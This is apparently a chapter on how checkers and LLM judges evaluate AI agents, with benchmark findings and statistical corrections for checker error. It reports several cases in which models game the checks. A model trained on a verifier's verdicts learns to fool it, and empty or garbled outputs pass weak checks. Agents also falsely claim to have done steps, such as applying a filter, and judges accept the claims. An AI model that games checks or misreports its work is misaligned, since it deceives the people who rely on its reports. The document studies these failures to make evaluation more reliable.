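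The three-step checker also accepted some wrong answers. Because it tolerates a difference of 0.01%, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. That tolerance is reasonable for a rounded measurement, but not for a counting problem. Errors in the reference can also cause false acceptances, since a response with the same mistake will match. *Checking the Checkers* cites a sample of tasks that involve turning questions into database queries, 62% of which had annotation errors.

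A language model that compares the response with the reference can recognise many forms of a correct answer that rules miss. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct, while a trained language model accepted 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free text. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

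Huang and colleagues combined rules with a language model, which they consulted only when the rules rejected an answer. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. But the language model can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and an agent in training can learn to exploit this. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a checker to be more accurate on a fixed set of answers, a model trained on its verdicts learned to fool it. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text could fool checkers that write out their reasoning.

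### Checking a website or database

Many agents have to change something rather than report an answer. WebArena's developers built their own copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, so a program can inspect what the agent did. For questions, the benchmark's string evaluators compare the agent's whole reply with a reference or search it for required words, and a language model grades some replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the checks for other tasks. If the agent had to reach a certain page, the checker compares the final web address with the expected one. If it had to change something, a program examines the site, for example to see whether an item is in the cart. A task with several requirements succeeds only if the agent meets them all, as *Secure-CUA* (2026) notes.

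A state check examines the system itself rather than relying on the agent's account. An agent that claims to have posted a comment but never submitted it will fail the check. But the developer has to anticipate every state that should count as success and make sure the check rejects all others.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for this and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist separates *outcome validity*, whether a pass means the agent completed the task, from *task validity*, whether completing the task requires the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Seven of the ten had problems with outcome validity, and seven had problems with task validity. For state checks, the checklist requires developers to include every state a successful agent could produce, check parts of the system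 that should stay unchanged, and make sure that trivial changes can't pass.

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, shows what happens when doing nothing can pass. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the checker looks for an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38% beats the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o, though it never looks up a ticket or a rule.

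WebArena's string evaluators had a similar weakness. Some searched for the required words anywhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by listing every possible answer. When the correct answer was "N/A", the language model that graded the replies accepted an empty one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's evaluation problems inflated agents' scores by 1.4–5.2%.

Evaluators can also stop working after release. OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, some of which use live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues tested it, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46, often because the evaluator relied on page elements that no longer existed. This lowered a leading open agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

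Ambiguous instructions cause errors even when the evaluator works as designed. If a manager asks for the number of "successful orders" in March, one agent might count only completed orders, while another includes orders customers have paid for but not yet received. Both readings are reasonable, but the reference contains only one number, so one of the agents fails.

*WebArena Verified* revises the benchmark after an audit of all 812 tasks. It clarifies ambiguous instructions and corrects checks that did not match their tasks. It also replaces the word searches with comparisons that take account of the type of answer, and requires agents to reply in a fixed format with a status code. For tasks that change a site, the checker also inspects the site's stored data. These changes reduced false rejections by about 11% on the one agent tested.

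Some of the new evaluators read a log of the requests that the agent's browser sent to the website. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, developers can use these logs to rescore old runs without running the websites again. But an evaluator that requires a particular browser request can reject an agent that made the same change another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares browser agents with agents that send commands directly to a site's programming interface. To score both fairly, it combines many of WebArena's original checks on the reply or the site's state with the revised instructions.

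False rejections remain common under the original evaluators. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the runs marked as failures for an agent based on GPT-5.5, on 165 selected WebArena tasks. In each of four versions of the agent, between 9 and 14 of these runs had succeeded. Some gave a correct answer in the wrong format, while others made the right change to the site but the final rule did not detect it. If every pass was correct, the evaluators rejected between 16% and 25% of the successful runs. The reviewers did not check the passes, so the study gives no estimate of false acceptances.

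The errors also distorted a comparison between versions. With a limit of 25 actions instead of 15, one version's score fell from 49 tasks to 43, as if the extra actions had made it worse. After human review, the scores were 58 and 57.

### Checking a formal proof

Proof checkers give the most reliable verdicts, but on a narrower question. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, someone first writes the theorem as a precise statement. The agent then writes a proof in the same language, and a core program called the *kernel* checks each step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true under Lean's rules, even if the agent is unreliable.

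The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found many ways for the two to differ. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning without causing an error. One statement included the inequality to be proved but omitted the second half of the problem, which was to determine when the two sides are equal. Another contained conditions that could never all hold, which made any conclusion trivial to prove.

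A formal statement that is weaker than the original problem leads to false acceptances, because an agent can prove it without solving the problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that a model still gets full credit for such a proof. A statement that is false by mistake leads to false rejections, because no agent can prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 provably flawed statements on which two models had scored zero. One model then solved three of them, and the other model solved two.

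To measure how common such errors are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with a formal proof that something was wrong. These counts are not error rates, because many versions contain the same problems and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 came from one collection's use of axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The checks look only for mechanical errors, so they miss a statement that is well formed but describes the wrong problem.

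*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements led by Google DeepMind, gives some idea of how often mistakes occur even with expert review. Contributors have made 291 corrections to statements that did not match their intended meaning, which is about 4% of the collection if each correction concerned a different statement. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating a problem that was already clear and correct. In other cases, the original problem was incomplete. For example, one question by the mathematician Paul Erdős needed several extra conditions to match what he had presumably meant.

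The risk is greater when a model writes the formal statement. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, a project in which 60.7% of the statements with valid Lean syntax failed a later check of their meaning. An agent that translates a problem and then proves its own translation can therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Language models can help find these mismatches, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected as a challenge, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* also run automatic provers on their statements to look for proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements, so an unexpected solution to an open problem is a reason to check the formal statement for errors.

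It can be difficult to settle whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, as Erdős Problem 124 shows. Aristotle, an AI system, produced a proof that Lean accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof did not use it. The two accounts differ on how the theorem relates to the intended problem, but neither disputes the proof.

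Occasionally the checking software itself is at fault. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let a proof appear successful without the usual check by the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

### A correct result from a faulty method

A formal proof contains every step of the argument, so checking the proof also checks the method. Answer matching and most state checks test only the result. A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, so an answer checker would pass the work even though the method is wrong. The same method fails on 12/24, where cancelling the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

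Guessing can produce a correct answer too. An agent that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend questions that are hard to guess. An agent may also make the right change to a system's state but damage something else, and a state check detects this only if it also covers what should have stayed the same. A lucky success does more harm if the agent turns it into a lesson for later tasks.

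| Check | Typical error | Cost | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form | Very cheap to run, but someone must supply a correct reference | Questions with a short, definite answer |
| State check | Errs in both directions: misses valid results, or accepts trivial or incomplete ones | Developers must write checks for the tasks, maintain them and reset the system between runs | Work on websites, databases and applications that a program can inspect |
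| Proof checker | Rarely accepts an invalid proof, but can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement | Automatic once the proof exists, but experts must translate the problem and review the statement | Mathematics and software properties that people can state formally |

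## Language models as judges of an agent's work

Answer matching, state checks and proof checkers all need someone to specify the correct result in advance. That is hard when many results would be acceptable. If a user asks an agent for a logo with a triangle in it, a program can't check the file against one reference image, because many logos would satisfy the request. A person can judge the logo, but reviewing long tasks is slow. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) reports that reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recorded computer tasks, or 15 minutes on each.

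An LLM judge can review an agent's work without a program written for each task, but it usually estimates success from a record that the agent partly wrote.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

A judge receives an instruction, the user's request and some record of the attempt. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes WebJudge, a judge for web agents. The model first lists the key points of the request that a successful attempt must satisfy, such as the location and rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and the system keeps only those that reach a set score. Finally, the model receives the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

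Some judges receive only the last screenshot of the agent's run, while others receive every screenshot or a text description of each page. Many also receive the agent's reasoning or its final reply, as ReasoningBank's judge does.

A judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in its input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, demonstrated this by inserting one fault into each of a set of correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk. Four of the fault types left the agent's final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the original correct runs at the same rates, because its input was identical, so its flags didn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and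 none of 100 correct runs. Faults in long, real tasks are probably harder to find than those in a small scripted environment.

A judge that reads the agent's reasoning counts a statement such as "I applied the filter" as part of the evidence, while a state check does not. But such a judge can also accept correct results that a fixed program would reject. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a full sentence that names the park, even though a language model can easily recognise that answer as correct.

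### How judges compare with people

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had six experts label 1,302 trajectories from agents working on five sets of web tasks. They compared the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels. For each judge, they reported the precision of a pass and the *recall*, which is the share of successful attempts that the judge passes and equals 1 − *r*.

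None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of each judge's passes were wrong. The benchmarks' rule-based checkers had higher precision, but they rejected 44% of the successful attempts. The two kinds of checker therefore distorted the agents' scores in opposite directions. On WebArena, for example, experts found that a GPT-4o agent had succeeded on 42.3% of the tasks, but the rule-based checker passed 25.6% and a GPT-4o judge passed 50.0%.

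Later judges accept fewer failed attempts but reject more successful ones. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0% precision on the same benchmark. But it passed only 33.3% of the WebArena attempts by an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the experts passed 55.1%. Even if every pass was right, the judge rejected about 40% of that agent's successes.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer judges on 292 of the trajectories, of which 32% were successful. The judges that write out a verdict had precision between 77% and 89%, but passed only 35% to 65% of the successes. These figures imply that they passed at most about 9% of the failures (*a*). Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability of success, passed more of both. With a pass mark of 0.5, it passed 88% of the successes and about 22% of the failures. A developer could make it stricter by raising the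 pass mark.

| Checker | Precision of a pass | Successes passed (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| *All five sets of web tasks* | | |
| Rule-based checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with a text description of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the same description | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, with summaries of each change on the page | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| *292 trajectories from three of the sets* | | |
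| Newer judges that write out a verdict | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% |

Results on phone tasks look better, though they come from an easier mix of attempts, 53% of which had succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five language models on 931 human-labelled attempts. The verdicts were right between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time. The human annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of labels, so some attempts are hard for anyone to classify. A simple judge that received evenly spaced screenshots did at least as well as most of the more elaborate methods. The choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%, but with the two weakest methods excluded, the method explained only 11% and the model 49%.

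Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. Wang and colleagues examined the hardest cases for two of the models and found that one mostly rejected successes and the other mostly accepted failures. An agent that stores only its successes would learn many more false lessons from the second model's verdicts.

A judge can also estimate an agent's success rate fairly well while misjudging many individual attempts. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge modelled on WebJudge gave the wrong verdict on 21 of 150 attempts, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails. Because the errors partly cancelled, the measured success rate was only 4.7 percentage points too low. That rate is useful for comparing agents, but an agent that learns from each verdict still receives all 21 wrong ones.

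### Passing work that looks complete

In the AgentHorizon benchmark, the failed attempts look like competent work. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Lù and colleagues then swapped the recordings within each pair to create failures. Each failure therefore shows a person properly completing a task slightly different from the one in the instruction. In one case, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, but the person draws a pentagon. The rest of the 115-step recording, including recolouring and exporting the logo, follows the request, so the judge has to identify the wrong shape to find the mistake.

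The main test set contains 528 of these tasks, selected because three other models often misjudged them. When GPT-5.5 received the full record directly, it passed 56% of the valid recordings and failed to reject 19% of the mismatched ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, passed 94% of the valid recordings but failed to reject 38% of the mismatched ones. No agent had written reasoning or claims that could mislead the judges, so they made these errors by overlooking or misreading details.

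LLM judges miss similar details when they grade real agents. One user in the AgentRewardBench data asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart but never bought it. The judge passed the attempt and described the cereal as purchased.

Side effects are especially hard for judges to detect. In Lù and colleagues' tests on web agents, only about 7% of the side-effect warnings from a GPT-4o mini judge were correct. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* still detected side effects poorly, although they reliably recognised when an agent was repeating the same actions. A pass from a judge is weak evidence that the agent changed nothing else.

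### Believing the agent's account

A judge may also accept an agent's confident claim even when the record contradicts it. One user asked an agent to open the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote in its reasoning that this was the one the user wanted. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. In another case, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but then wrote that it had applied it, and the judge accepted that claim too.

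Lù and colleagues don't count how often each of these cases occurs, but a comparison by Xue and colleagues gives some idea of their effect on accuracy. They tested a judge from an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, that relies on the agent's final reply and its screenshots. With GPT-4o as the model, its verdicts on five web agents matched human labels 73.9% of the time. WebJudge, which sees neither the agent's reasoning nor its reply, matched them about 83% of the time with the same model. Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in the replies often caused false passes. The two judges also selected screenshots differently, so the invented claims may not explain the whole gap.

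Removing everything the agent wrote can make a judge less accurate, because the agent's reasoning can help explain what it did. When Wang and colleagues gave judges only three screenshots from each phone task, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% but made no difference for an older Qwen model.

Superficial wording alone has raised false acceptance sharply in some experiments, even when the work itself was no better.

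### Judging work by the same model

Many systems use the same language model as agent and judge. Xue and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured their own text. They expect this *self-preference* to matter less for WebJudge, whose input is mainly screenshots of websites rather than text from the agent.

The AgentRewardBench figures for WebArena show no sign that the GPT-4o judge favoured its own model. It put the GPT-4o agent's success rate 7.7 points above the experts' figure, and overestimated the Claude agent by 9.0 points, the Llama agent by 5.2 and the Qwen agent by 19.3. This is a rough check, and false passes and false fails may have cancelled to different degrees in these net differences.

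Even without self-preference, a judge and an agent that use the same model can share errors, just as an agent's code and its own tests can. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its own work on simulated telecom support tasks. On average, it scored its failed attempts slightly higher than its successful ones, so the scores were useless for telling them apart. Without a different model as judge for comparison, we can't know how much of this came from shared errors.

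### Order, length and repetition

Research on chat models has also found that a judge may favour an answer because of where it appears (position bias) or how long it is (verbosity bias). Position bias arises when a judge compares several candidates, as when an agent generates five patches and asks it to pick one, but not when the judge passes or fails a single attempt.

Judges can also be less reliable when a trajectory is long. OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. Xue and colleagues found that two earlier judges agreed with people much less on Operator's longer attempts. One judge received every screenshot, which overloaded the model, while the other received only the last, so it missed the earlier steps. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even on attempts with 80 actions.

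Adding material doesn't help if the judge can no longer read the details. In the phone study, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, but 86.6% accurate with 192 very small screenshots at about the same cost.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same attempt. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times on the same attempts, the measured success rates varied little, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. But this doesn't show that the individual verdicts were stable, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the success rate.

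How often different models disagree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet reviewed 150 trajectories and decided whether each attempt had failed and whether the fault lay with the agent, the checker or the task. They disagreed on the verdict or the source of the fault in 74 cases. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents that follow a user's personal preferences, breaks success down into specific criteria. Two judges that applied those criteria agreed on 96.4% of the success labels.

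Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict can remove random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 and Claude caught few of the real errors in other models' answers, and majority voting didn't help. A panel of different models offers more protection, unless they all misread the record in the same way.

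### References and rubrics

A reference answer adds evidence as long as it comes from a reliable source other than the model. The judge then only has to decide whether two answers match instead of solving the problem itself, as in the mathematics checkers that combine rules with a language model. A reference is less useful for tasks that involve actions. For example, the judge can use it to check whether an agent chose the right flight, but not whether the agent completed the booking.

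A *rubric* lists the specific requirements that an attempt must meet. An expert can use it to add information that the request left out, such as a company's rules for refunds. A rubric that a model derives from the request only reorganises what the judge already had, based on the model's interpretation of what the user meant. It may still help the judge check every requirement.

The results for rubrics are mixed. *iPrefBench* reports that its rubric-based judge agreed with human labels on 97.0% of 100 attempts, but only one person labelled each attempt, and the figure doesn't separate false passes from false fails. In Wang and colleagues' phone study, a judge that first broke each task into necessary sub-goals was 78.1% to 83.7% accurate, depending on the model, while the simple judge with evenly spaced screenshots was 84.9% to 90.9% accurate. A model can omit or invent a requirement when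 it writes the sub-goals, and the later steps then repeat the mistake.

Asgari and colleagues describe RubricForge, a system that revises its rubric using trajectories whose true outcomes are already known. This roughly halves the number of false passes, but it requires those outcomes in advance.

### Judges that inspect the work

Some judges can use tools to open particular screenshots, search the list of actions and return to a suspicious step. Lù and colleagues compared these judges with direct judging, in which the judge receives the whole record at once, on the hard AgentHorizon tasks. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives the approximate factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of success. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as an error, so a few of the mismatched recordings in the table may not have received a pass.

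| Model | How it judges | Valid recordings passed | Mismatched recordings not rejected | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Directly | 56.4% | 19.3% | × 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 10.0% | × 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Directly | 70.0% | 15.3% | × 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 65.6% | 10.3% | × 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Directly | 93.8% | 38.5% | × 2.4 |
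| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 34.6% | × 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Directly | 63.0% | 42.9% | × 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | With tools | 61.7% | 68.1% | × 0.9 |

Tools made GPT-5.5 a much more reliable judge. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a pass from GPT-5.5 would mean a 56% chance of success without tools and 75% with them. Qwen became slightly less reliable with tools, mainly because it rejected more valid work. When Gemma used tools, its pass was no longer evidence of success. A judge with tools has to decide where to look, and a weaker model may look in the wrong places.

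These judges searched the same recording that the direct judges received, so the tools helped GPT-5.5 find evidence but didn't add any. A judge that can act in the agent's environment can gather new evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, for example by opening the finished spreadsheet or querying the database that the agent claims to have updated. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for judges of this kind. The judge still has to choose the right record and know what it should contain, so a misreading of the request can go undetected.

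### Evaluators that the agent designs

In SelfSuite, a system by Asgari and colleagues, the agent's own model designs its evaluator. Before the agent starts work in a new environment, the model reads the public description, the rules and the list of available tools, then writes a set of judges, usually one to three. One might check whether the final state is right, and another whether the agent followed the rules. The model also sets the pass mark, and the system then keeps the whole set fixed.

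For each task, the model lists the criteria for success and supports each one with a quotation from the request. A further check drops any criterion that the public materials don't support. When the agent finishes an attempt, the software runs read-only queries on the resulting state, such as the customer's updated booking, and gives the results to the judges. If the attempt fails, the agent receives feedback and tries once more. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores clearly higher.

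The state queries add evidence, unlike the criteria, which are another opinion from the same model. Asgari and colleagues can't tell how much the queries contributed, because every version they tested used them. Using a single judge instead of several, and dropping the list of criteria, made no clear difference. Removing the second attempt lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from knowing when to retry, not from detailed criteria.

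Over five repeats on two benchmarks, SelfSuite with GPT-5.5 raised the average success rate from 76.4% to 82.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.3 to 12.3 points, so the gain could be close to zero. SelfSuite also uses more computation than the plain agent, which has only one attempt.

Two sets of judges for the same airline support environment gave very different results. One passed only 6% of the tasks, although the agent succeeded on 66%. This did little harm, because a false fail led only to an unnecessary retry. The other set passed 67.5%. The researchers had tried to adjust this second set using ten expert-labeled tasks, but the adjustment failed their test, so they kept the original. The difference therefore seems to come from what the model happened to write each time.

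Asgari and colleagues measured the error rates of four sets of judges after this adjustment, which changed only the retail set. Each set rejected between 23% and 26% of successful attempts, but the false acceptance rates varied much more. The table lists these rates, and its last column again gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of success.

| Tasks | Failures passed (*a*) | Successes rejected (*r*) | Effect of a pass on the odds |
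|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 13% | 23% | × 5.9 |
| Everyday apps, controlled through code | 29% | 23% | × 2.7 |
| Airline support | 39% | 26% | × 1.9 |
| Retail support | 53% | 25% | × 1.4 |

In retail, the judges passed more than half of the failed attempts, even though they could see the resulting state. Most of their passing verdicts were still correct because the agent succeeded on 84% of these tasks, but the verdicts added little information beyond that success rate. The gain from retrying was also smallest in retail and largest in telecom, where the judges were best at recognising failures.

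### Learning from what happened after each step

A judge normally reviews an attempt after it ends. A *critic* can also estimate, before each action, whether the action is likely to help. It can't know the result at that point, and a command that looks sensible may still fail because a file is missing.

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a record of how earlier actions turned out. When a task ends, a language model reviews the whole trajectory, including what happened after each action, and labels every action as productive or unproductive. It repeats this review five times, and the system stores each action with its majority label, the feedback that followed and the critic's original estimate. When the agent later proposes a similar action, the critic receives two productive and two unproductive past examples, which can show where it was overconfident.

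The feedback is evidence from the environment, but the labels are a model's interpretation of it, and the same model also acts as agent and critic. Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the labels with ones derived from reference solutions or similar rules. They measured the critic's *calibration error*, roughly the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of actions that were productive.

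With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, the error was 0.318 without stored examples, 0.176 with examples the model had labelled itself, and 0.169 with reference labels. The gap between the two kinds of label was larger on a set of phone tasks, where the model's own labels reduced the error from 0.229 to 0.183 and the reference labels reduced it to 0.154.

In one test on Mind2Web, using one vote instead of five raised the error from 0.176 to 0.204. In another, showing the critic only productive examples raised it to 0.241, so examples of failure reduced the error more than the extra votes did.

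A better-calibrated critic may still be poor at picking out good actions. Only 19.4% of the agent's actions on Mind2Web were productive according to the reference labels. Keeping only the half with the highest critic confidence raised this to 28.8%, so most of the remaining actions were still labelled unproductive. These labels are strict, since an action can help without matching the reference. More of the actions counted as productive when a more lenient language model judged them.

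## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A checker's error rates can differ between domains. Asgari and colleagues' judges, for example, passed 13% of failures in telecom support but 53% in retail. A developer who wants to know how far to trust a verdict therefore has to measure *a* and *r* on their own agent's attempts rather than rely on published rates.

### Auditing a sample of attempts

The developer draws a random sample of the agent's attempts, has someone label the true outcome of each, and compares the labels with the checker's verdicts. Suppose an audit of 200 attempts gives these counts:

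| True outcome | Checker passed | Checker failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Failure | 35 | 105 | 140 |

The false acceptance rate *a* is 35/140, or 25%, and the false rejection rate *r* is 6/60, or 10%. If each label takes 15 minutes, as in the AgentHorizon reviews, the audit takes 50 hours.

The sample has to be random because a checker will look better on clear successes and obvious failures than on ordinary attempts. The labels also have to be independent of the checker. If the same model supplies both the labels and the verdicts, shared errors will make the measured error rates too low. Human labels aren't always independent either. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls labels towards that verdict.

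When an agent usually succeeds, a few labelling mistakes can distort the checker's measured false acceptance rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 840 of 1,000 attempts and its checker makes no errors, but the labeller marks 5% of the successes as failures. Of the 202 attempts labelled as failures, the checker will have accepted 42, giving it an apparent false acceptance rate of 21%. A second labeller can catch such mistakes, but should review all the attempts labelled as failures. Reviewing only those the checker accepted would correct the labelling mistakes that make it look worse but leave those that make it look better.

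The developer should repeat the audit when the agent or the mix of tasks changes. An audit with equal numbers of telecom and retail failures would put the false acceptance rate of Asgari and colleagues' judges at 33%, far from the true rate on either kind of task. An agent can also change without being replaced, by updating its weights or memory, so an old audit may no longer describe its mistakes.

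### What overall accuracy hides

The checker in the example is right on 159 of 200 attempts, so its accuracy, or raw agreement with the labels, is 79.5%. You can't tell from its accuracy that it passed a quarter of the failures. Accuracy is even more misleading when most attempts succeed. In the retail tasks, where the agent succeeded 84% of the time, a judge that passed everything would have been 84% accurate. The actual judges caught nearly half of the failures but were only about 71% accurate.

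Choosing a judge by its accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more failures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a rule. The first judge was 85% accurate and missed 20 violations, while the second was 90% accurate and missed 36. The second was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 acceptable responses, which made up most of the sample.

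Measures such as Cohen's kappa adjust agreement for chance. Collot and colleagues point out that these measures still depend on how common each outcome is, and can fall close to zero when one outcome is rare, even if the judge recognises it well.

For an agent that learns from passes, *a* is especially important. For this reason, *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) defines score inflation using only incorrect episodes.

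### From the pass rate to the true success rate

With *a* and *r* from an audit, a developer can estimate the agent's true success rate on many more attempts without labelling them. Let *q* be the share of attempts that pass and *p* the share that truly succeed. The passes consist of the successes that the checker accepts and the failures that it wrongly accepts, so

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

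Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *r*), and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) developed it for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease.

Suppose the checker from the audit passes 45% of the agent's next 1,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is (0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.10), or about 31%. Of the 450 passes, about 277 are successes and 173 are failures, a precision of about 62%. The correction estimates how many passes are wrong, but not which ones. Some training methods use the same two error rates to correct individual rewards.

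The uncorrected pass rate is too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate equals *a*/(*a* + *r*), about 71% for this checker. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass only 83.5% of the time.

The checker also shrinks the measured difference between two agents, because it multiplies the true difference by 1 − *a* − *r*, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.65, so a true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 6.5. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by *J*, or by *balanced accuracy*, which is (*J* + 1)/2 and ranks judges in the same order. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy led 75.2% of the time to the judge that best ranked a group of models, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

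But the judge with the highest *J* is not always the best one to learn from. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, one judge finds 50 of 200 positive cases and raises 20 false alarms, while the other finds 40 and raises none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the first. If the positive cases were successful attempts, an agent that stores every pass would be better off with the second, because it would store ten fewer good examples but 20 fewer bad ones.

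### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 31% estimate is less precise than it looks because *a* and *r* come from only 200 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The formula accounts for uncertainty in the pass rate and both error rates. A basic version gives a range of about 21% to 40% for the example. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, intervals from the full version contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected pass rate almost never did, except at a few success rates where the errors cancelled out.

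Collecting more verdicts doesn't help much if the audit is too small. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

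A small audit can make the corrected success rate negative, which is impossible for a real rate. This happens when *q* is lower than the estimate of *a*. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate can also mean that the checker's error rates have changed since the audit.

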